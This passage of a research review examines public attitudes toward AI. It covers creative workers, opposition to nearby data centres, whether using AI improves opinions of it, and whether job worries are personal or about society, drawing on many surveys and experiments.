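Adobe, which sells Photoshop and its own AI image generator, found much more favourable attitudes. *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and classed only 10% as "Deliberate Skeptics". Half of American professionals were excited about AI in their work, compared with 36% in the UK and 30% in Japan.

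Adobe has a commercial interest in these results, and its survey excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI, which probably removed some people who avoid it. The survey is still useful because its respondents disagreed enough to allow comparisons that Jiang and colleagues' sample can't support.

People who like AI may still see it as a threat. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), a separate survey, reports that 86% of working creatives were positive about AI on balance and 46% were likely to call it a threat to their profession. If both figures describe the same group, at least 32% held both views.

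Independent surveys confirm that some creators benefit from AI, but they also show that more are harmed than Adobe's tone suggests. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 visual creators in spring 2026. AI had reduced the income of 22% and increased that of 9%, while 49% had seen no change, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. In a 2024 study of 335 British creative workers, many said AI had made them more productive or helped them learn, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. Freelancers and translators reported more harm. Respondents were more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about those they had already experienced, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Key Findings*.

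Adobe's figures for different occupations offer a rough way to compare fear for one's profession with the consent grievance:

| Occupation | Excited about AI | See it as a threat to their profession | Strongly oppose training without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 54% | 22% | 40% |
| Illustrators and artists | 42% | 17% | 48% |
| Photographers | 51% | 20% | 39% |
| Video professionals | 52% | 26% | 32% |

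Illustrators were the least excited about AI, yet they were the least likely to see it as a threat to their profession. They stood out for opposing training without consent. Video professionals felt the most threatened, but they were about as excited about AI as photographers were and objected least to the way companies train their models.

The comparison covers only four occupations and gives no group sizes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Many AI enthusiasts also object to companies training AI on artists' work without consent, so that objection alone doesn't separate supporters from opponents. In the large group that Adobe calls the "Pragmatic Middle", 86% said AI had been good for their work, and 92% thought companies shouldn't train it on artists' work without consent.

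## Do people who live with data centres turn against AI?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers that store information and run software, including AI models. It also needs cooling systems and backup generators (University of Georgia, *Data Centers*, 2025). Data centres are a useful test of the harm explanation because researchers can find out who lives near one much more easily than who has lost a commission to AI.

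### What neighbours can lose and gain

Data centres' national use of electricity and water is clearer than how it affects the people nearby. Fortune (2026) puts their share of US electricity consumption at about 4.4%, up from 1.9% in 2018, and their water use at an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, triple the 2014 figure. But national totals don't show whether a particular town's wells are running low. Noise and the loss of open land also vary by site.

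Researchers disagree about the effect on power bills. A huge new customer can raise prices if the utility has to build power stations and lines to serve it, but it can also lower them by sharing the fixed costs of the existing grid. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) notes that states where electricity demand grew tended to have below-average price increases. Growing demand may have held prices down, or developers may have picked places where they expected power to stay cheap. The paper uses instrumental variables, as Caprettini and Voth did for threshing machines, to separate the two explanations. It warns that past prices may be a poor guide if supply becomes scarce.

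*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs more than doubled in residential neighbourhoods with data centres. Suppliers pay these wholesale costs, and household bills don't rise in step with them.

The main local gains from data centres are tax revenue and jobs. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23% of Americans think data centres are mostly good for local tax revenue and 12% think they are mostly bad. For local jobs, the figures are 25% and 15%. Americans are much more negative about the effect on home energy costs, which 6% call mostly good and 38% mostly bad.

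### Opposition near home and in general

In the summer of 2026, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 14% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). About four months earlier, 49% opposed them, 21% supported them and 30% took neither side, according to the Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

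Gallup asked a similar question in March 2026 without a neutral option. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were against and 27% in favour. Opposition was 22 points higher than in Annenberg's spring survey, but support was only 6 points higher. This suggests that most people who are neutral about a local data centre lean against it, whereas those who are neutral about AI as a whole seem to lean slightly towards it. The comparison is rough because Gallup interviewed people by telephone and Annenberg mostly online.

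Later polls vary widely in the level of opposition they report, but the upward trend is clearer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports in *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) that 46% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities in its August 2026 poll. The same month, 75% of voters opposed one near their community in a poll for Heatmap Pro, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

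Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) compares opposition at three distances, using surveys of registered voters:

| Where the data centres would be | Opposed, March 2025 | Opposed, December 2025 | Opposed, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| On property near the voter's home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

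People are more opposed to a data centre near them than to data centres elsewhere in the country, but the gap hasn't grown. Local opposition was 12 points higher than national opposition in both March 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, opposition to building them anywhere in the country rose by 39 points. Whatever changed voters' minds must have turned them against data centres in general, not just against living near one.

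National opposition can still be self-interested. A voter may think a data centre 200 miles away will raise her power bill. In Change Research's December survey, 65% of respondents were very concerned about the effect of data centres on the prices Americans pay for energy.

### Do people near data centres think differently?

Americans who live within five miles of an operating or planned data centre have similar opinions to those farther away about data centres' effects on the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, found this by combining a map of sites with Pew Research Center's January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults. They also found that 38% of Americans live that close to an operating data centre, and another 4% only to a planned one.

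This counts against the idea that bad experiences with data centres drive opposition to them, but the comparison could miss effects on smaller groups of nearby residents. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, and most people inside it will never hear the cooling fans. People near planned sites, where disputes are most likely, make up less than a tenth of the nearby group. If they were 20 points more negative than everyone else, the whole group would be only about 2 points more negative on average.

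Seets and Radde found that 87% of operating data centres are in urban areas, where people tend to be younger and more Democratic than other Americans. Young adults and Democrats view data centres more negatively, so we'd expect people who live near them to be more negative even if the buildings had no effect on opinion. Therefore, even if these residents hold similar views to other Americans, living near a data centre might make people slightly more favourable, perhaps because some data centres cause little disturbance.

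Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a Milltown Partners poll of 6,872 registered voters, in which only 8% of opponents of data centres knew of one near their home. That figure shows very little without the share among all voters, which Bove reports was also 8%. If both figures are right, people who know of a data centre nearby are no more likely to oppose data centres than anyone else. Many people also don't know what is near them, since 38% live within five miles of a data centre.

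People's views of data centres seem to depend more on how much they have heard about them than on where they live. Gramlich and colleagues found that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought the centres were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already worry about energy costs may read more about data centres, so hearing about them may not have caused the whole difference.

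Distance from a data centre is a particularly poor measure of harm from higher power bills. A grid spreads its costs over a whole region, so a household 50 miles away may pay as much extra as one next door. A better test would compare people whose bills rose a lot with similar people whose bills barely changed. Pew grouped people by distance and compared their views of data centres rather than AI, so its comparison can't show whether higher bills turn anyone against AI.

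Comparing places with and without disputes creates another problem. Global Strategy Group's *Climate Power Data Center Survey* (2026) included an extra sample of 272 rural voters in counties with "contested data center activity". Observed opposition was one of the criteria for calling a county contested, so voters there could be more hostile simply because of how the counties were chosen.

Researchers will have a better opportunity to study this in the next few years. Developers plan more than 1,500 data centres, 39% of them in counties that don't have one yet, according to Seets and Radde. Researchers could interview residents before a developer announces a site and again after it opens, then compare them with residents of places the developer considered but rejected.

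### How Wilmington voted

On 3 November 2026, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings that would have allowed data centres. Other communities voted on similar questions the same day. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) identified 42 ballot questions in 39 communities across eight states, 32 of them binding. Opponents of data centres won all 42, with a median of 77.2% of the vote and never less than 60.1%.

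Party made little difference. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77.0% of the two-party presidential vote, 79.7% took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7%, the figure was 82.4%.

These votes had consequences, so they are harder to dismiss than poll answers. But a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting a project, so the 39 communities probably aren't typical. Ballots also don't record voters' reasons, so the results don't distinguish a Wilmington resident who feared for the water supply from one who wanted to slow down AI.

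When residents elsewhere give reasons, they mostly talk about resources. Residents of Tucson, Arizona, objected to a proposed data centre because of the water it would use, according to *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025). A Texas woman told Change Research that data centres were "hogging electricity" where the grid was already fragile. Another respondent worried about noise but considered data centres an "important part of the emerging economy".

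### Are people objecting to the building or to AI?

National surveys of opponents show similar results. Bove reports that the most common objections in Gallup's poll were to water use, energy use and electricity prices. The Washington Times (2026) adds that 22% of opponents mentioned quality of life, 20% their living costs and only 14% negative views of AI. Since 71% of adults opposed a local data centre, about one adult in ten both opposed one and gave negative views of AI as a reason.

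*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres into for, against and neutral, then grouped the arguments against. Resource use made up 42.8% of these arguments, and complaints about secrecy and the choice of site made up 34.2%. The sorting rules inflated the share for resources because they counted any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposition. Someone who supported a project but worried about its water supply could be counted as an opponent.

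The reasons opponents give may also understate how much AI matters to them. An official deciding on a planning application can act on complaints about noise or water but can't do much about a general dislike of AI, so opponents who care most about AI have good reason to argue about water. Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Bove that some people see stopping data centres as a way to stop AI.

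Experiments and comparisons with other buildings could separate the two motives, but they disagree. In November 2025, the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about four kinds of project in their area, and converted the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives the results:

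| Project | Average support |
|---|---|
| E-commerce warehouse | 0.61 |
| Automobile factory | 0.57 |
| Data centre | 0.51 |
| Petrochemical facility | 0.37 |

Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. The belief that a data centre would improve the community's quality of life was tied to support nearly three times as strongly as any other factor. But that belief is very close to an overall opinion of the project, so someone who opposes a data centre because she detests AI may well say that it would make her town a worse place to live.

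The University of Virginia's National Security Institute reached the opposite conclusion from a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but when they considered a data centre they were judging the AI industry.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ansolabehere's survey predates much of the fall in support, while the institute began its research in June 2026. By that August, ITIF's poll found that data centres were the least popular of ten kinds of development, including warehouses and solar farms. Data centres may have become a symbol of AI in the months between.

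Yet mentioning AI made little difference in Change Research's April 2026 survey. Some voters read that data centres power technologies such as AI, while others read only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and local opposition hardly differed. By then, many voters probably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

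Promises about AI had a larger effect in a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of voters would keep out a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would keep out one with safety rules attached. The 19-point drop may show that people are thinking about AI, since safety rules wouldn't reduce a data centre's water use or noise. It may also show that people prefer any project that comes with a promise. Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026), written for the climate campaign Climate Power, found voters receptive to data centres that run on clean energy, so each poll found that voters liked the condition its sponsor favours.

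Milltown Partners found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition to data centres better than living near one, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Living near one predicts almost nothing, so a better predictor could still be weak. Milltown also advises leading AI companies, as Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) notes. Its poll is an outlier, with 38% supporting a data centre near their home and 34% opposing it.

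Many people who don't support a local data centre say money would change their minds. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that the median non-supporter would support one for a one-off tax rebate of $10,000, while 22% wanted more than $1 million. The median fits an objection to local harms, for which a company could compensate people. But someone could accept $10,000 and still dislike AI, and people could name a higher price without turning down real money.

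### Does opposition spread from data centres to AI?

The Annenberg surveys give the best evidence on whether people who turn against data centres also turn against AI. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country didn't rise. If a quarter of the new opponents had also turned against AI, and nobody else had changed their mind, the negative share would have risen by 3 points. Each survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so they could have missed a spillover that small, but a large one is unlikely unless something else was improving people's opinion of AI.

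In the summer survey, heavy AI users were also almost as likely as non-users to oppose local data centres (60% against 64%), even though non-users were 25 points more likely to expect AI to be bad for the country. If a negative view of AI made people 30 points more likely to oppose a data centre, we'd expect a gap of about 7.5 points, not 4. The groups contained only about 450 and 280 people, so an effect of that size is still possible. But most heavy users who oppose a local data centre can't be doing so because they think AI is bad for the country, since 60% oppose one and only 29% expect AI to do more harm than good.

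## Does using AI make people like it more or less?

People who use AI like it much more than people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, frequent users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to be bad for the country. In the best experiment on this question, trying AI made people somewhat more favourable to it, but much of the gap probably exists because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it.

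The gap appears in very different groups. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Americans aged 14 to 29, and Google has published international figures.

| Survey | Opinion | Users | Non-users |
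|---|---|---|---|
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Optimistic about AI in their field of work | 75% | under 40% |
| Google | Excited about AI rather than concerned | 86% (those who use it "a lot") | 29% |
| Gallup | AI makes them excited | 44% (daily users) | 4% |
| Gallup | AI makes them angry | 18% (daily users) | 59% |

Nationality explains little of the gap in optimism between public-sector workers who use AI and those who don't. South Africans were the heaviest users and the most optimistic, and they made up about 31% of users but 9% of non-users. If 80% of South Africans and 58% of everyone else were optimistic, whether or not they used AI, the optimistic share would be about 5 points higher among users than non-users. The actual gap was at least 35 points.

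### Who takes up AI, and who gives it up

The whole gap could exist just because optimists were more likely to try AI. If 38% of the non-users were optimistic, then about 65% of all the public-sector workers were. The gap would appear if 85% of the optimists and 53% of the other workers had tried AI at work. Those rates are plausible, because most of these workers seem to have chosen to use AI themselves. In the EU, 65% of them used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

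Some people avoid AI because they already dislike it. Among American workers who don't use the AI tools available at their company, 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, and about four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, worried about data privacy or doubtful that it could help, according to Gallup findings reported by Daily Sabah.

Bad experiences also lead some people to stop using AI. A lawyer told Daily Sabah that she had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up. If people like her stop using it, average satisfaction among the remaining users will rise. This could explain why students' average rating of AI's usefulness in *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) rose from 2.78 among non-users to 4.06 among those with more than two years' experience. Esnaashari and colleagues seem to have reduced this effect by counting former users, about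 11% of their sample, as users.

Gallup's 37-country survey has the same limitation. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said that frequent use of AI was associated with more trust and less worry, but that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

### What happened when chance decided who used ChatGPT

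Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), in *Rage against the machine?*, removed selection by letting chance decide who used AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants had to:

- improve an email about a workplace dispute;
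- judge how persuasive two opposing texts were;
- answer questions about a complicated text.

Everyone then answered questions about AI, their own job and social policy. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but on average it did neither.

In Haslberger and colleagues' 2024 draft, using ChatGPT improved people's opinion of AI and reduced their support for restricting it. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think that AI products did more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

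The ChatGPT group was also more supportive of "activating" social policies, which help people find work or adapt to changes in it. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) gives retraining and job guarantees as examples. Since people in the group were no more afraid for their own jobs, Haslberger and colleagues suggest that using AI made them think about workers it might harm. The researchers hadn't registered this explanation before running the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

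Using ChatGPT may have raised job fears in some groups and lowered them in others, which the average effect would not show. Among people without a degree, 6% of those who worked without ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone better with technology, compared with 14% of those who used it. Among women, the figure was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Few people in any group were afraid, and the researchers compared many groups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

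The experiment's biggest limitation is that it dates from July 2023, when ChatGPT was much weaker than today's models and most workplaces had not yet adopted generative AI. The researchers expect that fear of job loss may rise as AI becomes more capable and more common at work.

The sample also left out everyone who had refused to open a ChatGPT account, probably the people most opposed to AI. But most participants weren't enthusiasts: only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23% never used it despite having an account. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the tasks, in a survey that typically took 28 minutes in total, so the effect may have worn off within days.

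Even so, the effects are much smaller than the gap between users and non-users in ordinary surveys. One session improved opinions by 5 to 8 points, while public-sector users were at least 35 points more optimistic than non-users. The questions and samples differ, and months of use could change opinions more than one session. But unless the effect grows a great deal with continued use, most of the gap must come from differences in who chooses to use AI.

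### Do people come to like AI over time?

In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful over repeated sessions, and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. These were opinions of one chatbot, however, and someone can come to like a chatbot while still wanting governments to restrain the company that makes it.

Using AI can also become a habit. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who did their first tasks with AI were more likely to use it for later tasks than people in a control group. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that talking to an AI for emotional support changed people's later preferences even when they hadn't chosen to talk to one.

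But people can come to rely on AI more without liking it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. The sample was small and had no comparison group, but the result suggests that people can feel less strongly about AI as it becomes a routine part of their lives.

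### Why hasn't more use improved public opinion?

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% thought AI would benefit society, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Overall concern about AI barely changed over roughly the same period.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that using AI improves people's opinion of it. Even if use caused the entire 25-point gap between frequent users and non-users in the Annenberg survey, 16% of adults taking up chatbots would reduce total opposition by only

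0.16 × 25 = 4 points.

If the effect were 8 points, as in the ChatGPT experiment, the reduction would be 1.3 points. A modest amount of bad news about AI could cancel out either reduction.

Opinion among young people is harder to explain. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet they are the age group most sceptical about AI's future. In Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, even daily users became less positive between 2025 and 2026. The share who said AI made them excited fell from 62% to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 49% to 38%. Daily use hardly changed over the year, so reluctant new users are unlikely to be the reason.

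However, daily users didn't become significantly angrier or more anxious. Anger among all the young people surveyed rose from 22% to 31%. If it stayed flat among daily users, it rose by about 12 points among everyone else. Daily users seem to have lost some enthusiasm, while the others seem to have become more hostile.

### Does required use turn people against AI?

Some employers now require staff to use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some employers give each employee a quota of tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model processes), while others require a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) reports that workers face pressure to use AI even where it slows them down.

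Requiring employees to use AI could make AI users look more negative about it without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 100 employees use AI by choice and 75 of them like it. Their employer then makes 25 reluctant colleagues use it, of whom only 5 like it. The share of users who like AI falls from 75% to 64%.

Managers seem to like AI more than other workers do, and they are more likely to decide how it is used than to have it imposed on them. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of workers' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. People at director level or above wrote about AI most positively, while insurance claims adjusters were among the most negative. Merchant argues that power explains the difference. Software engineers were also more positive than negative, even though AI can do a lot of their work.

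The public-sector survey gives some support to Merchant's argument. It found that 73% of supervisors were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of other staff. Supervisors also used AI more (84% against 68%), but that would explain only about 6 points of the 13-point difference, even if use caused the whole gap in optimism between users and non-users. The rest could be due to supervisors' greater control over their work, but they may also have better pay and more secure jobs, which could explain it too.

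Required use at work can't explain most of the public's opposition, because most people who use chatbots use them mainly for personal reasons. In August 2025, Civiqs found that 38% of American adults had done so, while 13% had used them mainly for work.

AI can also be hard to avoid outside work. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued in October 2026 that people resent companies' efforts to push AI into every part of life more than the technology itself. This would explain why someone might choose to use ChatGPT but be annoyed when her bank, search engine and phone add AI features she didn't ask for.

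### Other people's AI

People can mostly choose when to use AI, but not how much AI output others send them. A job applicant may be delighted with a chatbot that writes her cover letter in a minute, but the recruiter then receives hundreds of similar letters and has to find another way to tell the applicants apart. Even if the applicant and the recruiter both use AI every day, other people's use of it may leave them both worse off.

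Even people who work in technology complain about low-quality AI output at work, which critics call "workslop". *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the chief executive of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-generated internal messages after her employees inundated her with them.

People also seem to trust their own use of AI more than other people's. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that most consumers trust themselves to use AI, although trust in the AI industry has declined since October 2025. In Gallup's survey of young people, 69% of employed respondents said they would trust work done without AI more than work done with it, though about half of their generation uses AI at least weekly.

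Some reasons people give for calling AI unsafe come from using it, and others come from what they see around them. Civiqs found that 21% were mainly concerned about mistakes and false output, and one respondent wrote that AI had given them incorrect information several times. Another 8% mainly mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and impersonation, which people can encounter without using a chatbot.

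If unwanted AI output is turning people against AI, opinion should worsen among both users and non-users as AI use spreads, while users continue to like it more than non-users do. That fits what has happened among young Americans, but bad news about jobs could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly varying how much AI-generated material appears in people's social media feeds, then asking what they think of AI.

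### Better tools, less excitement

Between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys of young people, the share who agreed that AI helps people finish work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who thought it speeds up learning fell from 53% to 46%. AI became much more capable over that period, so both shares should have risen if young people's opinions depended on how well the tools worked.

Users may have learned from experience that AI saved them less time than they first thought. *The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. The novelty may also have worn off, which would explain why daily users became less excited but not angrier.

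As AI becomes more capable, people could also grow more afraid of it because they see how much of their work it can do. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios for *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that young people's anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. But daily users, who see the most of what AI can do, didn't become significantly angrier or more anxious. If fear for their jobs is driving young people's anger, that fear probably comes more from news and failed job searches than from using chatbots.

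### Useful and threatening at once

Hartley and colleagues found that heavier users of AI at work were more afraid of losing their jobs to it. They can still like AI more than other people do, because the abilities that make a tool useful can also make it threatening.

Many people are both optimistic and worried about AI. A study in 47 countries found that 68% of people were optimistic and 61% were worried, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. At least 29% must therefore have been both. Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*.

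Heavier use doesn't always go with more fear, however. Among the public-sector workers, 16% of users were concerned about job security, compared with 23% of non-users. Government jobs may be safer, and few of these workers' employers had formally adopted AI, so workers may have been less likely to see a useful chatbot as a replacement. Workers who already felt secure may also have been more willing to try AI, which could explain the difference.

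Users are more optimistic about AI, but they may not understand its risks any better. *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) suggests that experienced users may be overconfident and underestimate generative AI's threats to society, while less experienced people may overestimate them.

People do not necessarily turn against AI when it makes their work more demanding. More than half of South African users said generative AI had increased what was expected of them at work, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the United States. Yet South Africans were the most optimistic about AI of all the workers surveyed.

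## Are people worried for themselves or for others?

Americans expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The gap between negative and positive expectations was 24 points for society and 8 points for themselves.

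The gap is larger in Britain. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 69% of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses and 38% about their own job, so at least 31% worried about the economy but not about their own job. It also reports that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, while 55% of workers weren't worried about AI replacing their own job, though those two figures come from different groups and different questions.

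Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports a similar result from a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, in which 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general and 24% called it a threat to their own career. The pattern seems to predate ChatGPT. A study by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), whose first version dates from July 2022, found that most people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter worried about their own prospects.

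This gap can exist without anyone being mistaken. If AI destroyed one job in ten, unemployment would be widespread, yet nine in ten workers would be right to expect to keep their jobs.

The gap between worry for oneself and worry for society also isn't the same in every country. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries. Google DeepMind, an AI company and one of Jacobs's employers, supported the survey. Workers in the UK and the United States rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and India rated it as worse for themselves. The measure of personal threat included AI's effect on the worker's industry and the chance that AI would significantly change the worker's job, so even a worker who welcomed such changes would score higher for personal threat. But Jacobs used the same questions in every country, so the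 measure alone doesn't explain why the countries differ.

### Worrying about the country

Political scientists developed the idea of sociotropic concern to explain elections. Voters often turn against the government when they think the national economy is doing badly, but less reliably when their own finances have suffered. Similarly, a nurse who feels secure in her job may oppose AI because she expects it to put office workers out of work.

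She may feel sorry for the office workers, or she may expect higher taxes and a worse job market for her son. Her concern is sociotropic either way, because the term means that people are judging the state of the country, whether or not their reasons are selfish.

The British results fit this account well. Graduates were more worried than other workers about their own jobs (45% versus 34%), but worry about the economic impact of job losses varied little with education. 69% of workers and 69% of the public as a whole were worried about that impact, so people without a job must have been about as worried as people with one. If people worried about the economy mainly because they feared for their own jobs, graduates should have been more worried about it than other workers, and retired people less.

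### Do people underestimate their own risk?

Another possible explanation is that people underestimate the risk to themselves. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers, cites a 2023 experiment in which workers underestimated how far technology could automate their occupations, and changed their training plans when researchers corrected them. If many people make this mistake, self-interested opposition to AI could grow a great deal once they recognize the risk.

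But whether workers underestimate the risk depends on the benchmark. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that the public's median guess was that AI could perform or enhance tasks in 35% of British workers' jobs, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70%. By that standard, people underestimate how many jobs AI could affect. However, Hartley and colleagues' comparison of workers' fears with job losses so far suggested that workers are too pessimistic.

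People also rate themselves more favourably than others on questions unrelated to jobs. In the King's College London study, 60% of the public thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. This tendency may explain some of the gap between people's fears for their own jobs and their fears for jobs across society.

### Fear for the household, and the party gap

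Many people fear for their families, a concern that falls somewhere between self-interest and concern for strangers. In the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% didn't worry about it at all, according to The Star. In Britain, half of parents with children under 30 were worried about AI's effect on their child's career, and 15% were excited about it.

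A question about a household will also produce a higher figure than a question about one job. If both members of a couple work, and each job independently has the 27% chance of causing worry that Saad reports for workers in general, then the share of couples with at least one job to worry about is

1 − (0.73 × 0.73) = 47%.

So the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't necessarily mean that people are more pessimistic about their relatives' jobs than about their own.

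The worry was similarly common across age, gender and education groups, but 61% of Democrats had it, compared with 47% of Republicans. Education partly explains why Democrats use AI more at work, but it can't explain this gap in the same way, because graduates and non-graduates were about equally worried.

It is less clear whether Democrats think they face a greater personal risk. Bloom and Makridis found almost no difference between the parties in the share of workers who thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years. But the Economic Innovation Group found that Democrats were eight or nine points more likely than other workers to call AI a threat to their own career. Party might affect how much people worry about a given risk rather than how large they think it is. Americans also tend to be more pessimistic about the economy when the other party holds the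 presidency, so the gap might shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

### News and political leaders

Few people can observe the national job market directly, so much of what they believe about it must come from other people. In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In the same poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one. Reuters doesn't report whether people who had followed the news were more negative. Even if they were, they might have followed it because they already distrusted AI.

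Party leaders could be another influence. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about who would win and lose from AI correlated with party preferences. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists favoured education and retraining. But voters may choose a party that already shares their outlook instead of adopting the party's view.

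Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment on the effects of political messages about automation and AI. In October and November 2024 they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some, chosen at random, read a statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. One version of the statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, another warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a third combined the two.

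In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the share citing job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. The optimistic statement lowered the share wanting intervention by 2.6 points. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

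Battiston and colleagues conclude that people's concern about job loss is sociotropic, meaning that they worry about its effect on society rather than on themselves. Their study is good evidence that demand for action on AI can rise without any rise in personal fear. It also suggests that people's view of society can come from politicians, since three paragraphs from a fictional politician changed it.

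Politicians probably didn't create most of the pessimism, though. The researchers found that parties rarely mentioned AI or automation in their platforms or on social media, yet 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. News coverage and AI companies' forecasts are more likely sources.

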